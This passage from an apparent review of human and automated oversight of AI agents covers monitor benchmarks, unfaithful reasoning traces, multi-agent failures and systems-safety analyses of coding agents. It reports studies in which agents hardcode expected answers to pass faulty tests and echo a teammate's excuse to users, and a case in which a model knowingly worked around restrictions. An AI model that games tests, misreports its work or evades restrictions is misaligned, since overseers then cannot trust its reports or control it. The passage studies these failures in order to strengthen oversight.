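Software could also read the trace first and pick out the decisions that a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors. It has three sets of 100 software cases. In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from a task document, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies. In another, they changed five behaviours in each program without making any existing test fail. The last set uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection and the evidence for it.

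Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the raw records of real sessions. The models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. When the researchers organised each record into a graph linking every request, action and response to its source, the range rose only to 37% to 61%. Long sessions, where a person most needs help, were harder. For three models working from the raw record, the average fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

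A monitor can also find the right lines without correctly explaining what changed. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the silently changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. An alert from such a monitor should link to the original code and requirement, because the monitor's description of the problem may be wrong.

The benchmark tests models and doesn't measure whether people catch more faults with a monitor's help. The real sessions include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Alerts would be most valuable for the decisions that users overlook, and detection rates for those could be lower. Faas and colleagues' workshop participants wanted something simpler, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A company could provide this by showing how often the agent's past changes of the same kind were faulty.

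### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Live monitoring can make people notice less of what is around the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they may not want. One page, for example, had a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing eight others. The screen showed the agent's written plan next to its actions. Participants could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

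Tang and colleagues' table shows that supervision improved avoidance in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in 4 and reduced it in 2, although they write that it improved avoidance in 14. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that made registration look compulsory.

The agent itself may account for much of the improvement. Without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, avoidance with a human supervisor ranged from 25% to 82%, so asking people to decide often didn't lead to the right decision. Skipping a task could also count as avoidance even if the participant hadn't spotted the manipulation.

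Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One said, "I did not even see other ones." The split screen also made supervision harder. Eight people described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

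The researchers recommend putting short reasons and highlights on the web page itself. That would save people from switching between panels, but highlighting only what the agent looked at could narrow their attention further. Showing the options the agent passed over would address this narrow focus more directly.

### Explanations and written reasoning

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a set of five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If the coding agent writes "Order 1187 now refunds $42 and keeps the $8 delivery charge", the reviewer can look up the order. A reassurance such as "I carefully followed the refund policy" gives the reviewer nothing to look up, and may lead them to read the code expecting it to follow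 the policy.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a problem that the final summary leaves out. In Tang and colleagues' tests without supervisors, two models noted that the data-sharing box was already ticked and left it ticked. A supervisor who read that line would have had a good reason to step in. But the agents also avoided many dark patterns without mentioning them, so the written reasoning was a poor record of what had affected their choices. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning may be a rationalisation. Operator's reasons are even weaker evidence, because it didn't show them by default and the researchers had to ask for them after each task.

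*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reported a more direct test in which researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to check an answer more closely, but the result supports checking even when the reasoning looks clean.

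### Uncertainty displays and forced judgment

An interface can show people where to doubt the AI. Colour-coded ratings and accuracy figures helped the physicians in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, but the question marks and crosses in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist did not help its users. One plausible reason is that the physicians' ratings came from other models, while the checklist relied on the agent's own claims. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but a deployer would be wise to take uncertainty ratings from a source other than the AI being supervised.

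Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The interface might hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a judgment, or require the reviewer to answer a question about the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that these designs reduced overreliance, but people often disliked the versions that worked best.

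*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two exercises for reducing overreliance on AI with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining the exercises seemed to be ineffective or even harmful.

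However, participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. A company that surveyed its reviewers to choose between the two would probably pick the weaker one. For the refund change, the better question would be something like "What does this plan assume about delivery charges?"

Forcing designs, which are meant to make people think, don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

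Even a question that adds no mental load takes time. One minute on each of 40 changes would take up 40 minutes of the reviewer's day, and by the end of the week the reviewer would probably be copying many of the answers from the day before. The company could instead ask the question once for each plan, and again only for changes that move money or cannot be undone.

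## Team coordination among people and agents

An agent, a developer, a reviewer and a monitoring team handle the refund change, and a fault has to get past all of them to do lasting harm. That protection is weaker if none of them checks a particular point or if their checks tend to miss the same faults.

### Responsibility, handovers and speaking up

Responsibility becomes unclear when a company tells people to "review the change" without saying what each of them should check. Suppose the change alters a refund rule. The reviewer may trust the developer on the rule because the developer wrote the task description, while the developer may leave it to the reviewer, who knows the payments code. Both approve in good faith, and the log shows two approvals even though neither person checked the rule. The company could avoid this by making one person responsible for running last month's orders through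 the new rule.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors in supervising automation. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published an experiment with a simulated flight task, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Two-person crews missed unreported problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed problems the aid hadn't reported.

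Handovers can lose information even when responsibility is clear. Suppose the developer goes home while the agent is halfway through the refund change. The colleague who takes over needs to know what the agent has done, what nobody has confirmed and which permissions are still open. The agent's summary may not mention that it guessed a column name.

Medicine has some of the better evidence on structured handovers. In a 2014 study at nine hospitals, Amy Starmer and colleagues taught junior doctors to cover a fixed list of points at each shift change and had the doctor taking over repeat the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may explain some of the fall.

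People may also notice a fault and keep quiet. A junior reviewer who doubts the refund rule has to contradict a senior engineer who has already approved it, or an agent whose last two hundred changes were fine. If the reviewer is wrong, they have delayed the release for nothing.

### Crew training in aviation

Airlines had trouble with team coordination in the 1970s. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and flight engineer knew that fuel was running low, but they didn't warn the captain forcefully enough to make him act. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

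NASA held a workshop on crew communication in 1979, and United Airlines started one of the first full training programmes in 1981. In this training, now called crew resource management, crews practise communication as a skill. Captains learn to ask whether anyone has doubts, and junior crew members learn to state a concern plainly and repeat it if nobody responds. Crews rehearse this in simulated flights and then discuss how they worked together.

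Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards. There is fairly good evidence that it changes how crews communicate, but the studies couldn't establish whether it prevented accidents. Accidents are too rare for a simple comparison, and airlines introduced better aircraft and warning systems over the same decades, so there is only weak evidence of how many lives the training has saved.

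A software company could measure the effect on its reviewers more directly by training half of its review teams, planting faults in changes that a senior engineer appears to have approved, and counting how often junior reviewers in each group object. But challenging an agent takes a different technique from challenging a captain, because a model may give a fluent argument for a wrong answer or change a right one when a user pushes back. The reviewer will learn more by asking for a test result than by asking whether the agent is sure.

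### How groups of agents fail

Companies can also split the agent's work among several agents. One might plan the refund change, another write it and another test it, and each handover between them can lose information. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied recorded runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks and built a taxonomy of their failures, known as MAST. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups, shown here with examples from the refund case:

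| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| System design | The planner's instructions leave out the rule on delivery charges. |
| Misalignment between agents | The coding agent guesses a column name and doesn't tell the testing agent. |
| Task verification | The testing agent confirms that the code runs but never checks a refund. |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the full data set of 1,642 traces. The taxonomy is useful as a list of failures to test for, but model-written labels are a weak basis for estimating how common each failure is. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal, and that model judges can disagree about the cause even when given the same information.

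Errors spread when agents accept what they receive from other agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised each other's answers. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A supervisor who sees only the final answer could mistake the agents' agreement for independent confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency of agents to reinforce each other's errors "conformity bias".

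Checking each agent separately won't catch every problem. The planner, coder and tester could each follow their instructions and still produce an incorrect refund if the instructions don't fit together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* therefore argues for checks on the whole system as well as on its parts.

### One agent or several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. They tested up to nine models on each of six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In an independent group, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, the agents debate each other. A hybrid group has a lead agent and some direct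 contact between the other agents.

| Task | Success with one agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
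| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Groups did well at financial analysis because several agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the lead agent split them into needless jobs, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see.

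Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, since decentralised groups did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and extra agents hardly helped on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time. The results for software faults and command-line work are less certain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

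Kim and colleagues write that independent groups of agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures create, not of how many more answers are wrong. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised groups on 53.7%, and independent groups on 63.0%, which is about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Errors don't spread between agents in an independent group because the agents never read each other's work. Their errors go straight into the final answer because nothing checks them.

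Multi-agent systems can also get credit for gains that need no communication between agents. Accuracy usually rises when a model answers a question several times and software picks the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with Choi and colleagues' results for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the same agents' answers from before they debated, so debating lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, even though the result was still 4.5 points above a single run.

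The same thing happened in most of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. Multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single model could sample several answers.

A simple calculation shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in one round, and b the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Accuracy falls if it starts above a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so a group that starts at 85% drops to 81% after one round, because 4.5% of the agents switch to the right answer and 8.5% switch to a wrong one. The calculation leaves out how many peers hold each answer, which probably matters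 in practice.

Discussion can add information only if the agents have different evidence to share, and they also have to use it well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among agents, debate was more accurate than a set of separate answers that took less compute, but less accurate than random guessing among the four choices.

### An agent that admits to cheating

One agent's message can also make another more likely to break a rule. Ozer and colleagues tested this in November 2026, using their programming tasks in which one test contradicts the instructions. They put 1,260 agents in 420 teams of three and gave each team a scripted fourth member, which behaved in one of three ways, chosen at random. In some teams, it posted that it had written the expected answer into its code to pass its own faulty test, and that everyone did this. In others, it posted that it had left the test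 failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it posted nothing.

The first pilot nearly failed because many agents never read the message. They had to call a tool to open the team chat, and a notice of new messages appeared only with the result of their next tool call. The 36 agents running on the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol submitted their work right after their first test run, so the notice came too late and none of them read the message. The researchers then attached the notice to the most recent tool result, which the agent had not yet seen. In the main experiment, 79% of the agents whose teammate posted something read it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still never did.

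| Model | Cheated after no message | Cheated after an honest message | Cheated after a message admitting cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

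Both effects are statistically significant, but they depend heavily on one model, DeepSeek. Without it, the bad example would have raised cheating by only about half a percentage point, and the good example would have lowered it by about 3 points instead of 7. Timing explains part of this, because in 86% of cases GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected answer into its code before its first test run, and no later message could prevent that.

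Agents also adopted the scripted teammate's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice when they had read or could read the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate posted nothing. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was "following the team's established practice". The Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in at least 87% of their reports, and the other models did so in at most 20%.

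When agents were told that a human auditor reviewed the chat, the share that broke the rule against discussing their tasks there rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have treated the chat as a place to report problems. The experiment covers only one message about one kind of rule. A practical lesson from the pilot is that deployers should log whether and when each agent opens a warning in a shared channel, because a warning that arrives after the agent has submitted its work is no use.

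### Checks that fail together

A second checker is useful only for catching faults that the first one missed. If both have trouble detecting the same faults, the second adds little, even if its overall record is good.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) is optimistic about pairing people with AI, arguing that an imperfect model can make laboratory work much safer because people and models miss different hazards. A model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. In Radpour's example, a person who spots 80% of hazards works with an AI that spots 70%. They both miss a hazard in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so together they spot 94%. If the person is tired and spots only half, the pair still spots 85%.

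This multiplication assumes that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Without that assumption, the share they both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. At 20%, the AI adds nothing, because it misses every hazard that the person misses. Radpour writes that the errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI acts as an extra check, but he doesn't measure the correlation. He acknowledges that people may ignore the AI's warnings, and that the most dangerous situation is when they defer to its mistakes. His argument is convincing for lapses caused by tiredness, but weaker for a cleanly written refund rule that is wrong, because the person and the AI could both miss the error.

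THERP has formulas for checks that aren't independent. The analyst starts with N, the chance that the second checker misses a fault when working alone, and judges how strongly the second check depends on the first. The formula then gives the chance that the second checker misses a fault that the first has already missed. In this table, N is 5%, and the first checker misses 10 of 50 faulty refund changes:

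| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate | Faults that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 5% | 0.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | 1.9 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | 5.3 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Even low dependence nearly doubles the number of faults that get through. For Radpour's pair, moderate dependence raises the share of hazards that both miss from 6% to 8%, and high dependence to 13%. The formulas are rules of thumb that give odd results at the extremes. With high dependence, for example, even a checker who never misses a fault when working alone would miss half of those that the first checker missed.

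A reviewer who reads the agent's account before the code makes a dependent check, because the account repeats any misunderstanding behind the code. A reviewer who would miss 5% of faults when checking independently might miss 19% with moderate dependence or 53% with high dependence.

The mammography experiment in the section on training suggests that high dependence can be realistic. Very experienced radiologists were wrong in 17.7% of cases with a correct suggestion and 54.5% with a wrong one, which is close to the 58.9% expected under high dependence if N is 17.7%. Inexperienced radiologists were wrong in 20.3% and 80.2% of cases, which puts them between high and complete dependence. The comparison is rough because N should be the error rate without any suggestion, and correct suggestions probably made the rates used here lower than that.

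### One model checking another

When the checkers are models, researchers can measure the dependence between their errors. If two checkers have the same miss rate N and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed is N + ρ(1 − N). THERP's low, moderate, high and complete levels of dependence correspond to correlations of 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1.

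In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above THERP's high dependence. At an error rate of 8%, when one of these models was wrong, another would also be wrong about 60% of the time. By the paper's formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, the three models provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

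Choosing a model from another company may not solve this. In the same study, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors.

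Leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open models (a correlation of 0.07), but the smaller models were right only 66% of the time. A vote among all eleven models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok. A company choosing a second checker therefore needs to consider its accuracy as well as its independence.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the answers hardly affected the correlation, but they report this for the weaker open models. For judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad reference answers could account for much of the overlap. Judging pairs of answers also differs from reviewing code. Still, the refund team would probably gain more from a program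 that recalculates last month's refunds than from a second model that reads the same change.

### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This doesn't show that the doctors improved on the AI. If an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

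*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more favourable for creating content. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems in them were mostly much weaker than current ones.

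More recent evidence shows that people and AI can work well together when each has a suitable part of the job. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which reported detection results for about 106,000 women in 2025, software rated mammograms by cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the higher-risk ones. Radiologists working this way found 29% more cancers than with the usual reading by two radiologists, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading. Because no group relied on the software alone, the trial can't show whether radiologists and software together do better than the better of the two alone.

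Software may already be much better than people at catching dangerous commands from a coding agent. In Anthropic's 2026 test, people stopped 13.6% of planted commands, while an automatic check blocked 89%. If either could stop a command and their misses were independent, together they would stop 90.5%, only 1.5 points more than the check alone. If a person instead had the final say on every command the check blocked, and was no more careful than in the test, only about 12% would be stopped. A warning from the check would presumably make people more careful, but they would have to uphold nearly every correct block to match the check alone.

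## How ordinary variation in several conditions combines

With SPAR-H, an analyst rates working conditions one at a time, so a reviewer whose time, training and screen are all normal keeps the nominal error rate. But conditions rated normal still vary. A request may be slightly vague, a review slightly short or a warning slightly late, and each is usually harmless because another part of the process makes up for it. When all three affect the same change to a refund rule, a wrong rule can reach customers even though no tool broke and everyone followed procedure.

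A nominal rate already includes some of these coincidences, because it is an average over ordinary work, but it can't show whether they are becoming more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vague requests, short reviews and late warnings each affect 10% of changes. If these problems occur independently, all three coincide in 1 change per 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of all changes fall in release weeks, when each problem affects 55% of changes, and that each affects only 5% in other weeks. A manager tracking the three averages would still see 10% for each, but all three problems would now coincide in about 17 changes per 1,000.

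### How FRAM describes work

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) describes a way to look for such combinations. The method, known as FRAM, assumes that work goes well and badly in much the same way. Instructions are never complete and time is limited, so people adjust to the circumstances. Their adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough. An analyst therefore studies how the job normally succeeds before asking why it went wrong on a particular occasion.

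The analyst first lists the functions, which are the things that people, organisations or machines have to do, such as "to review a change". Each function can have up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for the refund review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The submitted change |
| Output | The result | A decision to accept or reject |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The automatic tests have passed |
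| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A test environment |
| Control | What guides the function | The company's review rules |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and the order of events | The noon release |

A coupling exists when one function's output serves as another function's input, precondition, resource, control or time. Some function must produce each of these aspects, so tracing their sources helps the analyst find functions that everyone takes for granted. In Hollnagel's teaching example, making a cup of instant noodles, the two-to-three-minute wait had no source in his first model, so he had to add the function "to read the instructions". In the refund example, an analyst who asked where the noon deadline comes from would add "to schedule the release", and with it a person who could move the deadline.

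Next, the analyst describes how each output varies. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the next function's needs. An acceptable one requires some adjustment, and an imprecise one forces the next person to interpret or check it, which takes time they may need for other work. Precision therefore depends on who receives the output. A one-line request may be precise enough for the engineer who wrote the refund code but imprecise for an agent that has never seen it.

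Variation in one function can dampen or amplify variation in another. Hollnagel calls the noticeable variation that results from these interactions functional resonance, after the way small, well-timed pushes build up a large swing. The comparison is loose, because a standard analysis using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) involves no calculation.

### A coding agent as six functions

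In June 2026, Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues applied FRAM to a coding agent inside an unnamed, generic AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They divided the work into six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Task request, approvals during the session, submitted change |
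| Generate and execute code | Agent and its scaffold | Code, an explanation of it, session logs |
| Integrate changes | Automated checks, AI reviewer and human reviewer | Deployed code, updated codebase |
| Monitor the agent | Automated monitor and human analyst | Risk score |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing budget, file and network access, logging |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | System prompt, permissions, review requirements, alert thresholds |

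The first four are foreground functions, whose variation the researchers wanted to study. The last two are background functions, which they assumed would stay constant during a single coding task, though a constant policy can still be bad.

Most of the variation combines at integration, where the decision to accept or reject a change draws on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the review requirements and the monitor's risk score. Other functions have as many connections, but only integration has to turn four sources into a single yes or no. These sources seem less independent than Carlucci and colleagues claim. The developer may have endorsed the change because of the agent's explanation, and the monitor bases its score on the agent's session. The reviewer could therefore receive several reassuring signals that all depend on the same mistake.

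### One change on an ordinary morning

Suppose the developer asks the agent to "make refunds match what the customer paid". A request like this is usually clear enough, because the agent reads the existing code and keeps its exceptions. This time the agent takes the words literally and includes the delivery charge, which the existing code had excluded. It writes a test in which a customer who paid $50 gets $50 back, and accurately explains that refunds now equal the amount paid. The session ends at 11:15, the developer sees that the tests pass, and the change goes to review.

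The reviewer has a dozen changes to finish before noon and spends eight minutes on this one instead of the usual twelve. They notice the delivery charge, but the explanation describes the full refund as the purpose of the change, so they assume the policy is new. They approve it at 11:38. The monitor's score arrives at 11:45, after its normal delay of 30 minutes, and is slightly raised because the agent altered a payment rule. If the score had arrived before the approval, it would have prompted the reviewer to ask the developer a question. Instead, it goes into the analyst's queue for the afternoon, after the refunds go out at noon.

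In FRAM's terms, the request was acceptable but not precise, and the score was on time for the monitoring team but too late for the reviewer. A clearer request, a less crowded morning or a faster score would probably have stopped the fault.

An analyst using THERP would simply count the reviewer's missed fault. But the reviewer's assumption that an unusual rule reflects a new policy is probably right most of the time, so retraining the reviewer might not help much. The company could instead make the monitor's score a precondition for merging payment changes. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the score is a control on integration, so it guides the decision if it arrives in time but doesn't delay the merge if it is late. Making it a precondition would delay each payment change by up to half an hour.

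### Four ways the margin can shrink

The refund error could be a rare coincidence. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns in which ordinary use would make such coincidences more likely.

In the first, several controls drift together, because the policy function affects all four foreground functions at once. Over some months, the company grants exceptions to permissions and never withdraws them. It deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, although a rule that has never caught anything may guard against something rare. The decisions all loosen the controls because they respond to the same pressures, such as productivity targets and tiredness with false alarms. Eventually the same fault can pass every check, as in the release-week arithmetic above.

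The researchers also found that public documents from AI developers describe several controls, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, without naming anyone who keeps the underlying rules up to date, though such people may exist inside the companies. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues measured would fit the pattern of several controls weakening in the same company, but it concerns only one control.

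In the second pattern, a new model replaces the old one overnight while the monitoring is still tuned for the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at the company. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. A new internal model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying, and it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

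OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But OpenAI gives no counts, and safeguards designed around known failures should do well on those failures, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones. The case is good evidence that existing safeguards can be inadequate for a new model. It goes beyond FRAM's usual scope because FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and this model sometimes knowingly worked around restrictions.

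People can also keep relying on what they learned about an old model after it is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. If an update makes the AI more accurate overall but worse for those patients, she will trust it in the wrong cases. In the paper's user studies, a more accurate update could lower the combined performance of the person and the AI when it contradicted what the person had learned. Before changing models, the refund company could run the old and new models on the same tasks and show reviewers which tasks only the new model gets wrong. It could also plant the same faults before and after the change to see whether the monitor still catches them.

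The third pattern is a loop in which the agent writes code, the developer submits it, the company merges it, and the agent reads it as background for its next task. With each cycle, more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgment. In the refund example, the company has merged a test that requires a full refund. If someone later writes the correct rule, which excludes delivery charges, that test will fail, and a reviewer who compares the two versions may take the older one as the standard. The pattern depends on the agent repeating the same kind of mistake, since unrelated mistakes would be more likely to conflict and be noticed. A set of refund cases that finance staff write and the agent can't edit would break the loop.

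In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation anchors the review. The reviewer receives the code and the explanation together, and so tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of whether the intention was right. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving reviewers more time would not prevent it. The experiments on explanations and traces make the effect plausible, but they don't show how large it is in code review.

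### The same system in STPA

Carlucci and colleagues also analysed their generic company with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, provide the standard guide. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe:

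- nobody gives the command when safety requires it;
- someone gives it when it causes harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could occur. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, adds that accidents often happen when the controller misunderstands the process, like the reviewer who believed the refund policy had changed.

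In the shutdown described in the section on workload, the safety team gives the right order too late. By then, automated systems may also have picked up the agent's output, so that stopping the agent doesn't stop the harm. The order can miss its deadline even if every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration errors could be especially hard to overcome because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds.

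For the refund change, STPA would identify an approval that the reviewer should have withheld and a warning that came too late to prevent the payments. These findings lead directly to a design requirement, such as blocking the merge until the score arrives. FRAM is better suited to examining how the vague request, the crowded morning and the late score affected each other, and whether the combination is becoming more common. But the difference is one of emphasis, since Carlucci and colleagues' STPA scenarios also include supervisors who stop checking because of past success or gradually get used to warning signs.

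FRAM diagrams also leave out some of what STPA shows. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) contains an earlier FRAM diagram of ordinary code review and notes that the diagram doesn't show the control structure within the activities. Carlucci and colleagues recommend running STPA first and then using FRAM to examine how the hazards could develop in everyday work, although they themselves ran the two in parallel.

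### How much the patterns can support

FRAM is meant to model work as people actually do it, which analysts learn about through interviews and observation. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which mostly describe how the work is supposed to go. They also simplified the model by leaving out preconditions and time, and by treating reviewers' time as a resource that is always available. Their first pattern does include more changes competing for the same attention, but the model is a poor guide to how a deadline affects a review.

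The results also depend on the analysts' judgment, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, they link the late shutdown to safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, and not to another hazard on their list that seems a closer match, an agent that acts faster than its supervisors can detect and intervene. Another team could reasonably draw different functions and find different patterns.

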